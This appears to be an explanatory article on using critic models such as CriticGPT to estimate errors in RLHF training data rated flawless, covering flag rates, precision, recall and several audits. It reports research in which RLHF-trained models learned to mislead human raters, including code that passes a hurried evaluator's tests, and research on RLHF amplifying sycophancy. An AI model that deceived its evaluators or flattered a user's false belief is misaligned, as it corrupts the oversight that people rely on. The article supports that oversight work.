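# Using critic models to estimate errors in AI training data rated flawless

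## Flawless ratings, critic models and the error rate to be estimated

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers, and they train later versions of the model on those judgments. Some of the answers that judges rate flawless contain mistakes. To find out how many, a developer can run a second language model, called a critic, on these answers and have people check the problems it reports. Calculating a defensible error rate from the critic's reports takes some statistics, because critics miss real errors and also report errors that do not exist.

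### How a rating becomes a training signal

A large language model is first trained to predict text from a huge body of writing. This lets it continue almost any passage plausibly, but plausible continuations can be false or harmful, so developers train it further. The main way to do this with human judgment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, human raters rank several of the model's outputs against some criterion. Second, if more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score any output in a way that fits the rankings. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

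The third step usually uses a formula that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) present as the standard choice in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to question x. The probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training picks the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. The paper's running example is a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the rater preferred the second. Had the rater preferred the first, the same calculation would have raised the score of the wrong answer, because the formula has no term for whether an answer is true.

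A preference is a weak claim. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, points out that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternatives shown, all of which may be wrong. A rating of a single answer is a stronger claim. Developers mostly train on rankings but often keep ratings as extra information. For example, the raters for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) scored each output's quality from 1 to 7 and added other labels before ranking the outputs.

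What a top mark means depends on the rating instructions, which companies seldom publish. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reproduces NVIDIA's guide, in which raters score correctness from 0 to 4. A 4 means that the answer is completely correct, lacks no necessary detail and contains no false, misleading or made-up information. Raters can also tick boxes to report incorrect information, missing information or a key point they could not verify. The guide seems to allow a rater to give a 4 and still tick the box for an unverified point. Below, a flawless-rated output is an answer in the training data that got the top mark from a human rater who reported no problem with it.

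A flawless rating records that one person, with limited time and knowledge, saw nothing wrong, and a second person may well disagree. In the first HelpSteer dataset, a single rater scored each response. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues required at least three, and early on those raters agreed on correctness with a kappa of only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer guidelines and quality checks raised it to 0.72, and further filtering to 0.79, though this meant discarding about half of all annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also used three to five raters and excluded samples with wide disagreement from reward-model training, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. When only one person rates each answer, there is no disagreement to reveal the errors that person missed.

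### What a missed error does in training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a human rater approves it, and what score the training process gives it. The score imitates the rater's approval, so it misses the errors that raters miss. They ran RLHF on two small models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming, and had people judge the answers before and after, allowing three minutes per question and ten per program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering setup, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The programming model learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed the simple tests a hurried evaluator would think of.

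These were 7-billion-parameter models, far below the current frontier, but the mechanism does not obviously depend on size. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state it exactly. Suppose a share p of the untrained model's answers to some question has a bad trait. Idealised RLHF changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over answers with and without the trait, β is the strength of optimization and Z is a positive normalizing factor. The sign depends only on which group earns more reward. Their case is sycophancy, agreement with a user's false belief, though the result holds for any trait.

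The formula separates missed errors into two cases. If raters cannot see a certain kind of error and score answers containing it the same as answers without it, the difference is zero and training does nothing to remove the error. If the answers containing it also look better, perhaps because they are more confident or seem more complete, the difference is positive and training makes the error more common. Occasional slips by tired raters do little harm compared with errors that raters regularly miss, which a developer cannot find by rereading the ratings.

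### What a critic takes in and puts out

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, June 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built for this problem. CriticGPT is a model of the GPT-4 family that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique in plain text. The critique contains quoted passages from the answer, with a comment on what is wrong in each.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) shows one at work. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's solution turned the path into its absolute form and then used startswith() to test whether that text began with "/safedir". On ordinary inputs this works, and a rater who tried two or three paths would have seen nothing amiss. CriticGPT quoted the startswith() line and called the check insecure,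 because a user could get around it with similarly named directories or with symlinks. The path /safedir_old/passwords.txt, for instance, begins with the right characters and lies outside the directory. A symlink is a file that points to another location, so one placed inside /safedir can have an innocent path and still open something elsewhere. The critic recommended os.path.commonpath, which compares whole directory names, or some sturdier method. (Swapping in commonpath alone closes the first hole and leaves the second open.)

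The same critique also contains weaker objections, that the function opens files only for reading, although the task never required writing, and that it prints error messages. McAleese and colleagues comment that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these issues. A complaint that is true but too trivial to lower the rating is a nitpick. An invented flaw, a problem that the critic describes but that does not exist, is worse. At least one of CriticGPT's comments on a short encryption program described an invented flaw. Contractors graded critiques on a form with separate questions about nitpicks and "fake problems".

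Critic models can also leave errors unreported. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people who saw models' critiques of model-written summaries found 50% more flaws than people who did not. But the models were better at judging whether a summary was flawed than at describing the flaw. An uncriticized answer may therefore contain an error, even one that the critic has in some sense detected.

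For counting, a critique either flags an output, meaning that it names a problem, or it doesn't. Developers can partly choose how readily a critic flags outputs. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims catch more bugs but also contain more spurious complaints, and they built a search procedure with an adjustable length setting that lets developers choose the balance.

### The target: an error rate among passed answers

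The goal is to estimate the true error rate θ, which is the share (or prevalence) of all flawless-rated outputs that contain an error of an agreed severity. It is easy to confuse θ with two other rates. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers and 3,000 of them contain an error. Raters pass 600 of these as flawless. They also rate 5,400 of the 7,000 correct answers flawless and mark down the rest for style or incompleteness. The error rate of all outputs is 30%. The raters' miss rate, the kind of rate that Wen and colleagues measured, is 600 out of 3,000, or 20%. θ is 600 out of 6,000, or 10%. It depends on both the model and the raters, so it would fall if only the raters improved and rise if only the model got worse.

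The error rate depends heavily on the threshold chosen for "of an agreed severity". *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades errors in nine steps from 0 to 4. A wrong middle name in an essentially correct answer scores 1.0, the wrong country of origin for a person scores 2.0, and an answer built around the wrong law scores 3.0. In a pilot study, a human rater could reliably tell apart only six of the nine levels. Human checkers may therefore be unable to apply a fine threshold, and a loose one changes the estimate a great deal. For one body of Pali texts translated into English, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References* (2026) estimates that 2.9% of items have a major error and 12.2% have an error of any kind. A panel of language models labelled the errors, so neither figure reflects human judgement, but the fourfold difference comes entirely from the severity threshold.

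The error rate θ also makes sense only where an answer can be wrong whatever the rater thought of it, as with code that lets the wrong file through. Coyne distinguishes raters whose judgments are evidence about some fact from raters who have the authority to settle a question, as a representative body might. On matters of taste or community standards, the second description can be the right one, and then it is hard to say what a rater's "missed error" would be.

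### Four kinds of output

An output either contains an error or does not, and the critic either flags it or does not. In an example with 1,000 outputs rated flawless, 100 contain an error, so the error rate θ is 0.10. The critic flags 60% of the outputs with an error and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Contains no error | 90 | 810 | 900 |
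| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The top two rows describe the critic. Its recall is the share of outputs with an error that it flags, here 60/100 = 0.6. Recall is written Se because medical statistics calls it sensitivity. The critic's specificity, Sp, is the share of correct outputs that it leaves unflagged, here 810/900 = 0.9. The false-flag rate is one minus specificity, here 0.1.

A developer who runs an audit starts with only the bottom row. The flag rate, f, is the share of outputs that the critic flags, 150/1,000 = 0.15. It overstates θ in this example, since 90 of the 150 flags are false. Precision, the share of flags that point to a real error, is 60/150 = 0.4. The example assumes that when the critic flags a faulty output, it has found the actual fault, but real critics sometimes flag such an output for a different reason. Among the 850 unflagged outputs, 40 contain an error, so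 the unflagged error rate, m, is about 0.047.

Precision can't be observed directly. A developer can observe the confirmation rate, v, which is the share of flagged outputs in which a human checker confirms an error, meaning that the checker accepts the problem as real and serious enough to count. If the checker never errs, v equals precision. Neither is the error rate θ. The 24% that McAleese and colleagues obtained for ChatGPT training data is a confirmation rate among flagged answers, but SiliconANGLE (2024) reported it as the share of the flawless-rated data in which the critic found errors. The same mistake in the example above would turn a true error rate of 10% into 40%. Multiplying f by v avoids this mistake and gives 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 in the example. The product usually falls short of θ because it leaves out unflagged errors, of which the example has 40.

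Precision also changes when the same critic is applied to different data. If recall stays at 0.6 and specificity at 0.9 but only 20 of the 1,000 outputs contain an error, the critic raises 12 true flags and 98 false ones, and precision drops from 0.4 to about 0.11. The flag rate falls only from 15% to 11%, while θ falls from 10% to 2%. The fewer errors there are in the outputs rated flawless, the larger the share of false flags, and the more the result depends on the people who check them.

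Estimating θ starts with items that raters gave the top mark. A critic model flags possible problems in them, and a person checks whether each flagged problem is real and serious enough to count. The estimate comes from these counts, corrected for false flags and for errors the critic missed.

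## The CriticGPT audit of ChatGPT training data

The method began as a side experiment in a June 2024 paper by McAleese and colleagues about finding bugs in code. In one paragraph near the end, they described running their critic over ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless. They gave two percentages, 24% and 6%, but left out most of what a reader would need to turn either into an error rate. Their critic belonged to the GPT-4 family, which is several generations old, so the numbers apply to one critic's performance on one company's data in 2024.

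### The 2022 predecessor

CriticGPT grew out of work that OpenAI had published two years earlier. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) collected more than 6,000 requests for summaries, each about one aspect of a story or article, and had people criticize the summaries that a model wrote in response. One summary described a story about a quiet king as set in a medieval kingdom, and a person criticized it for not mentioning that the setting is a video game. The researchers then fine-tuned models to imitate these criticisms.

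This project already used planted errors. Some writers produced deliberately misleading summaries with a known flaw, so the researchers could count how often evaluators found it. OpenAI reported that evaluators working alone spotted the intended flaw 27% of the time, while those who saw eight model-written critiques spotted it 45% of the time.

When asked for a critique, the 2022 models had to produce one, even if the summary was perfect. Saunders and colleagues therefore also trained them to judge whether an answer contains any flaw and whether a given critique makes a valid point. Without some such filter, every output would get a critique, and the flag rate f would be 1 however many errors the data contained.

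### Training on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues worked with code instead of summaries and used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They took questions and answers from OpenAI's RLHF data, kept the responses in which at least half the lines were Python, and treated the largest block of code as the answer. They then put most of these answers through a step they call tampering.

In tampering, a contractor edits ChatGPT's code to introduce a subtle bug and writes the explanation a code reviewer would have given on catching it. The contractor also checks that a critic model misses the bug in at least one of three tries. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both researchers and critics to find. The team gave contractors a newer critic to test against twice during the project, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past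 ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

The same contractor next compares four critiques of the altered code. Three come from models, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor scores each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it names the planted bug, whether it misses any other severe problem, whether it contains a nitpick or an invented flaw, and how good it is overall compared with the other three. (Contractors tended to be generous to their own.)

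The remaining steps are ordinary RLHF. The team trained a reward model on the contractors' overall rankings, then trained the critic with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. CriticGPT missed far fewer planted bugs than a prompted ChatGPT, which by the team's own naive extrapolation would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few.

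McAleese and colleagues gave several reasons for planting bugs, which is laborious, instead of relying on critiques of unaltered answers. A contractor may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint about unaltered code is right, or may not notice that a critique missed an important problem. Many answers also have no severe problem to find. With a planted bug, the contractor knows at least one thing that a good critique must contain. Critics trained without the planted-bug data did far worse in automated tests, in which GPT-4 replaced the human graders.

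The team suspected that the cause was disagreement among contractors. Two contractors usually agreed on whether a critique named a specified bug. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was a low-rated response drawn at random from real data, with no bug specified. The audit's human reviewers were in much the same position, because they had an answer and a critique but no known error to check the critique against.

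### The search step

CriticGPT has two versions, and the audit used only one. The full version adds Force Sampling Beam Search, a search procedure with an adjustable length setting.

The search starts by inserting the mark that opens a quotation from the answer, so the model has to choose a passage and comment on it. It samples four continuations and keeps the two with the best reward-model scores. Then it inserts the mark again after each of those two, which forces a further comment, and samples four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The search picks the one with the highest value of

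reward score + λ × (number of quoted passages),

where λ is a setting that the developer chooses. (McAleese and colleagues call it the length modifier.) A higher λ favors longer critiques. The four settings that the team tried gave critiques with an average of two, three, four and five quoted passages, and four is the default in most of the paper's experiments.

The search version would be a poor tool for estimating an error rate from flags alone. It forces the critic to quote and comment on every answer at least once, so the flag rate would be close to 1 whether or not the answers had errors. The version the paper labels "RL only" skips the search and writes a single critique, which can finish without naming a problem. McAleese and colleagues used this version for the audit. They did not explain the choice, but it makes the absence of a flag somewhat informative.

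The version without the search is also more conservative, so its complaints are more often right but it misses more errors. On bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's code, its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt.

### Inserted bugs and detected bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on two collections of faulty code. Human Inserted Bugs contains tampered answers that they held back from training. Human Detected Bugs contains programming tasks from the ordinary labeling of ChatGPT's answers, where the original rater gave a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

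The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch, but a person invented them, so they are not a sample of ChatGPT's mistakes. The detected bugs are mistakes ChatGPT made, but somebody had already noticed every one of them, so they are easier to catch than ChatGPT's mistakes in general.

On inserted bugs, CriticGPT and prompted ChatGPT each caught substantially more than human contractors did. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of some of the bugs. On detected bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 62.8% of comparisons.

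Errors in flawless-rated outputs differ from both the detected and the inserted bugs. The model made these errors, as it did the detected bugs, but raters missed them. Inserted bugs are closer in difficulty, but the model did not make them. So neither test shows what share of the errors in flawless-rated data the critic would flag, and the team did not present either as an estimate of it. The mismatch was probably even larger because the critic's training and both tests used Python, while most of the audited outputs were not code.

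### What the audit did

McAleese and colleagues took a "large subset" of the ChatGPT training data that a first human annotator had rated flawless. For each output, they sampled one critique from the version of CriticGPT without the search. When the critique identified a problem, a human contractor reviewed the output with the critique in view and indicated whether the critique had found a problem that substantially decreased the answer's rating. In 24% of the reviewed cases, the contractor said that it had.

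For comparison, they also reported a separate replication without critiques. When one contractor had rated an output flawless, a second contractor rated it "similarly poorly" 6% of the time.

This was an impressive result for a critic trained on Python, and it supports the team's argument that critics generalize beyond code. Almost a quarter of the critic's complaints about material unlike its training data led a person to substantially lower a top rating. The result is weaker evidence of how much of the flawless-rated data was wrong, since the team was not trying to measure that.

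### From 24% of flagged outputs to a share of all outputs

Since the 24% is a confirmation rate, the outputs that the critic passed over are not in its denominator. The share of all flawless-rated outputs that the audit confirmed as faulty is therefore smaller by the factor f:

confirmed share = f × 0.24.

McAleese and colleagues did not publish f. The table shows the formula's results for three assumed values of f, with counts for a hypothetical pool of 10,000 outputs rated flawless.

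| Assumed flag rate f | Outputs flagged | Errors confirmed | Confirmed share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,500 | 600 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 1,200 | 12% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,400 | 24% |

Only the last row matches the result as the press reported it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s CriticGPT uses generative AI to spot errors in generative AI’s outputs* (2024) gives the 24% as a share of all the flawless-rated data, which would require the critic to have flagged every output. The original wording makes this unlikely, because the team sent outputs to reviewers "in cases where" the critique identified a problem, which suggests that it did not always find one.

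The mistake is easy to make because the paper gives the condition in one sentence and the percentage in the next. The true error rate θ could also be higher than 24%, since that figure is a ceiling only for the share with confirmed errors. A cautious critic working outside its training data may have missed many others.

OpenAI has published a flag rate for a later system, an automated code reviewer that can read a whole code repository and run the code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that OpenAI's coding agent Codex generated entirely by itself. Putting 0.36 into the formula gives a confirmed share of 8.6%, but this is not a reliable estimate for the ChatGPT training data. The pull requests were code, nobody had rated them flawless beforehand,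 and OpenAI had tuned the reviewer to raise few false alarms.

How often a critic flags problems also depends heavily on its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues could steer the Codex reviewer from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many findings as possible. A flag rate therefore applies only to a particular critic, set of instructions and dataset.

According to the same page, 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex's pull requests led the author to change the code. Multiplying 36% by 46% gives about 17%, but this is not the share of pull requests with a confirmed error. The 36% is a share of pull requests, while the 46% is a share of comments, and a pull request can receive several comments. Authors may also change code to satisfy a complaint about style, so a change does not confirm an error.

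### What the 6% can be compared with

McAleese and colleagues did not say whether the replication used the same outputs as the critic-assisted review, so the audit's two percentages may not show that people found four times as many problems with the critic's help.

If the second contractors, who saw no critiques, looked at the flagged outputs, then the 24% and 6% figures have the same denominator, and the critique made a second person four times as likely to mark an answer down, whatever the flag rate f. But if the replication drew on flawless-rated outputs in general, then 6% is a share of all such outputs and should be compared with f × 0.24, which exceeds 6% only if f is above 0.25. If f were 0.1, the critic and its reviewers would have confirmed errors in 2.4% of flawless-rated outputs, and a second rater reading all of them would have marked down more than twice as many.

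The wording slightly favors the second possibility, though not conclusively, because the replication concerned "completions rated 'flawless' by one contractor" with no mention of flags.

Either way, 24 of every 100 human reviews found a substantial problem when the contractor had a flagged output and a critique, compared with 6 of every 100 when the contractor had no critique and perhaps no flag. In the example with f at 0.1 and a pool of 10,000, using the critic takes 1,000 human reviews and confirms 240 errors, while rating everything a second time takes 10,000 reviews and marks down 600. A developer with a fixed budget for reviewers would therefore want the critic, but it is less useful for estimating θ, because no one has reviewed the 9,000 unflagged outputs a second time.

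The two figures may also cover slightly different events. The 24% includes only cases in which the contractor credited the critique with finding the problem, while the 6% includes low ratings given for any reason. A contractor who rejected a critique but noticed another serious mistake would apparently not add to the 24%. In the opposite direction, a persuasive critique can lead a reviewer to mark down an answer that was fine. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of CriticGPT that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing invented problems.

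### How large the audit was

McAleese and colleagues gave no counts for the audit, but they wrote in the abstract that their critics identified "hundreds of errors" in ChatGPT training data rated flawless. If "hundreds" means between 200 and just under 1,000 confirmed errors, each from a different output, then at the 24% confirmation rate, contractors reviewed roughly 800 to 4,000 flagged outputs (200/0.24 to 1,000/0.24). That range is a rough inference from the vague word "hundreds", and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

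Chance is a much smaller problem for the 24% than uncertainty about f. If contractors reviewed 800 outputs, the usual 95% interval is about 3 percentage points either side of 24%. If they reviewed 4,000, it is about 1.3 points. Depending on f, the confirmed share could be anywhere from a couple of percent to over 20%.

The same reasoning suggests a limit on f. The confirmed share is the number of confirmed errors divided by the number of outputs that the critic read. If there were fewer than 1,000 confirmed errors, the confirmed share can exceed 6% only if the critic read fewer than about 16,700 outputs. The team described the material as a large subset of all the flawless-rated data behind ChatGPT, so it may well have contained more outputs than that. If it did, the confirmed share was below 6% and f was below 0.25. This assumes that contractors reviewed every output that the critic flagged,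 as the description suggests. If they reviewed only some, the number of confirmed errors does not limit f in this way.

### Ranking the flagged outputs

The team also tried using the reward model to decide which outputs people should review first. The model had learned to predict contractors' rankings of critiques, so it could score critiques that no person had read. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized outputs with high-scoring critiques, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer invented flaws. The team gave no figures for either effect.

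Ranking suits a developer who wants to repair training data, because it concentrates reviewers' time where the errors are, but it can badly distort an estimate. In the middle row of the table, 5,000 of 10,000 outputs are flagged, and reviewing all the flagged outputs would confirm 1,200 errors, or 12% of the pool. If reviewers check only the 1,000 outputs with the best-scoring critiques and confirm errors in 400, the confirmation rate is 40%. Multiplying the flag rate by this confirmation rate gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, which is too high because the 40% applies only to the top 1,000. Those outputs are a tenth of the pool, so the ranked review by itself establishes a confirmed share of 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%.

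The researchers did not explicitly say that the published 24% comes from unranked flags, but it seems to, since they introduced the ranking as a further experiment.

### What OpenAI did not publish

The most damaging omission is the flag rate, which would have been enough to convert the 24% into a share of the flawless-rated data. McAleese and colleagues also left out how many outputs the critic read and flagged, how many the contractors reviewed, and how many errors they confirmed. The right two of these counts would have given the flag rate or the confirmed share directly. Neither percentage has a confidence interval, although the paper gives intervals for other results.

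The paper also does not define its severity threshold. A problem counted if it "substantially decreased the rating", but the paper does not say how many points that was or what scale the raters used. A threshold of three points on a seven-point scale would give a very different count from a threshold of one point. The paper is also unclear about what counted as naming a problem when a critique was vague or mildly worded, and f depends directly on that rule. Most tasks were not code, but there is no breakdown by task type, so the 24% may average a high confirmation rate on programming questions and a low one on everything else, or the reverse.

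Some of this is understandable. The flawless-rated data were part of the training data for a commercial product, which is the reason the team gave for not releasing its dataset. The audit was also a minor part of the project, and OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT didn't mention it.

OpenAI did say in the announcement that it was starting to build such critics into the process people use to label its training data. Eighteen months later, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" because it was designed for simpler tasks. They also wrote that internal use of the newer reviewer had exposed inconsistencies in evaluation datasets that OpenAI had previously trusted, but they gave no count of those either.

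## Critic audits of other material that people had approved

Since 2024, researchers have used language models to look for errors in published papers, summaries, preference labels and logic benchmarks, most of which people had already approved in some way. They published more of their counts than OpenAI did, so readers can usually work out the denominator of each percentage.

### Published machine-learning papers

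The largest of these audits covers papers that had passed peer review. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 randomly sampled papers from two conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and one journal, TMLR. The checker looks only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid proof steps and numbers that differ between a table and the text. One GPT-5 call lists possible mistakes. A second call drops the ones it considers false and marks any that could change a paper's results or their interpretation as potentially substantive.

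The checker flagged 4.66 mistakes per paper on average, and at least one in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers (99.2%). To estimate how many of these flags were real, Bianchi and colleagues drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag, divided them among themselves and judged all 316 flags. They confirmed 263 (83.2%). False flags typically came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one paper the conversion lost a square root sign, so the checker flagged a correct convergence rate as wrong.

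The team measured recall by planting 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker caught an average of 60.0% of these mistakes over three runs.

These results allow two adjustments to the 4.66 mistakes flagged per paper. Removing the false flags leaves 4.66 × 0.832, or about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. If the checker finds 60% of all mistakes, the total including those it missed is 3.9/0.60, or about 6.5 per paper.

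Neither input is very reliable. The 83.2% comes from papers that the researchers chose because they had a serious-looking flag. These papers averaged 5.3 flags each, and precision may differ in the roughly 73% of the 2,500 papers that had no serious-looking flag. The checker's own developers also judged whether its flags were correct. Still, outside experts have reached similar figures for other AI reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged criticisms of 82 manuscripts that *Nature* and its sister journals later published. They found 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for each paper's best human reviewer.

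Recall is the weaker input, since the checker may find planted mistakes more or less easily than natural ones. If it caught 40% of natural mistakes, the total would be nearly 10 per paper, and if it caught 80%, just under 5. Recall also varies a lot between systems and fields. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems caught 77% and 81% of the errors inserted into machine-learning papers, but 71% and 61% of those in astrophysics papers.

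Bianchi and colleagues call the number of mistakes their checker identified a "conservative lower estimate". That is right for the adjusted figure of 3.9, as long as the 83.2% precision holds. It is right for the unadjusted 4.66 only because the checker's precision was higher than its recall. Flags times precision equals mistakes times recall, so there are fewer flags than mistakes whenever precision exceeds recall. With a precision of 0.4 and the same recall, 4.66 flags would correspond to only about 3.1 mistakes.

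Human checking would probably not lower the 99.2% much, because a paper with five flags needs only one real mistake to count. But most of the mistakes are minor, so the figure mainly reflects a low threshold. The share of papers with a potentially substantive flag was 24% for ICLR, 31% for NeurIPS and 36% for TMLR. These shares depend on how the checker judged severity, and the researchers judged it differently. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as substantive and the researchers rated 86, with 62 rated substantive by both.

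### Summaries that annotators had labelled consistent

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a smaller audit that is closer in design to the CriticGPT audit. A language model looked for errors in 500 summaries that human annotators had labelled factually consistent with their source texts, and researchers reviewed the errors it proposed. They concluded that 128 summaries (25.6%) contained inconsistencies.

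The 25.6% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 24%, because it is a share of all the approved summaries, not just of those the model flagged. It corresponds to the confirmed share that OpenAI did not publish. With 500 summaries, its 95% interval is about ±4 percentage points. The true share of faulty summaries could be higher, because the model may have overlooked some errors. In a few cases the reviewers could not tell whether a proposed error was real.

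### Preference labels in HH-RLHF

The audit closest to RLHF training data, at least in the kind of judgment involved, covers HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Each record contains a conversation, two replies and a label marking the reply that a person preferred. Preferring a reply is weaker approval than rating it flawless, and an error here means that the label marks the worse reply.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited the 8,552 records in the dataset's test split, the part that developers hold back to evaluate models. They did not use a written critique. Their method works as follows:

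1. For each record, it finds the 15 records with the most similar conversations.
2. A 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, calculates how probable the person's choice is, first with no example and then after seeing each similar record and its label.
3. The method averages the changes in (log) probability and compares the average with those of the neighbouring records. It flags the extremes at both ends, which came to 450 records, or 5.3% of the split.
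4. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads each flagged record beside the neighbour that most contradicts it and decides whether either label is objectively wrong.

In one flagged record, a user who has been drinking asks whether he can drive and says he thinks he is fine. The label favors a reply suggesting that he try driving first to find out. The rejected reply advises him to take a bus or an Uber if he feels drunk.

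Gemini found wrong labels on 191 distinct records. Several percentages come out of this, and they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 31.5% | Flagged records whose own label Gemini judged wrong |
| 18.4% | Randomly chosen records whose own label Gemini judged wrong |
| 38.4% | Pairs of a flagged record and its neighbour with at least one wrong label (172 of 448 pairs with a usable verdict) |
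| 2.2% | The 191 wrong records as a share of all 8,552 |

Of the 450 flagged records, 31.5%, or about 141, had a wrong label. The other 50 or so of the 191 errors were counted only because Gemini also looked at the flagged records' neighbours. Dividing 191 by 450 gives 42%, which overstates the share of flagged records that were wrong.

Gemini faulted flagged records 1.7 times as often as random ones, so the flags carry some information. Without the random comparison group, the 31.5% could have meant either that the flagging method had found bad labels or that Gemini objects to about a third of all records.

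The random group also helps estimate how many errors there are among the records that nobody flagged. If Gemini would fault 18.4% of the whole split, that is about 1,570 records, and the flagged group contains about 141 of them, or 9%. So the method is useful for deciding what to review first, but by Gemini's standard it misses about nine in ten wrong labels. For the same reason, the 2.2% is a very low floor.

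Song and colleagues' method probably misses some systematic errors because it uses neighbouring labels as examples. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 document labels, explains that automated methods that learn from the labels they check need most of those labels to be right. Errors in that dataset were frequent and systematic, so a model trained on it learned the mistaken convention and was confident in the wrong labels. Song and colleagues' method does not train on the labels it audits, but if raters repeatedly reward the same flaw, the neighbouring labels will support the error. RLHF is most likely to amplify errors of this kind.

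### When a model confirms the flags

No person checked the HH-RLHF flags, so the 18.4% is not a human-confirmed error rate. Gemini may have been wrong or unusually strict on some of those records.

Song and colleagues tested how far the result depended on Gemini by giving the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini found a wrong label in 38.4% of pairs, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. All three gave the same verdict on only 48% of pairs, counting those they all faulted and those they all cleared. Three independent judges with those rates would agree on about 33%, so the models agreed only somewhat more often than chance. At least two models confirmed 118 of the errors, and all three confirmed 38. The number of confirmed errors thus ranges from 38 to 191, depending on how much agreement a developer requires.

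Requiring more judges to agree reduces the chance of a false confirmation, but by less than it would if the judges were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) explains that model judges can share training data and model families, so several may make the same mistake. A checking model can also share a mistake with the model that raised the flag, and would then confirm a flaw that doesn't exist.

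Song and colleagues offer two more pieces of evidence that the errors are real. First, three other models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors, compared with about 37% of the whole test split. The researchers acknowledge that this may partly reflect assumptions the models share. The second piece of evidence depends less on models' opinions. After correcting or removing the training labels that Gemini faulted, they retrained a model and scored it against the original human labels in the test split. Its accuracy rose from 68.45% to 68.96% in one run, but reached only 68.55% in another. This small gain does not show that most of the corrections were right.

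A model's verdicts also depend heavily on its instructions. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used models to find and check errors in clinical notes that AI scribes had drafted from consultations. Nobody had approved these notes, but the checking step is the same as in audits of approved material. The same model, given the same evidence, confirmed 9.3% of candidate errors when told to refute them wherever possible and 79.0% when given a lenient instruction.

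A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings that had passed the strict standard. The same physician reviewed nine candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and considered all nine genuine failures. A strict model checker can therefore have high precision and still reject real errors, which makes the confirmed share too low even before accounting for errors the critic missed. Human checkers have thresholds too, but an estimate based on their judgments at least counts errors that a person accepted.

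### Logic translations that people checked in full

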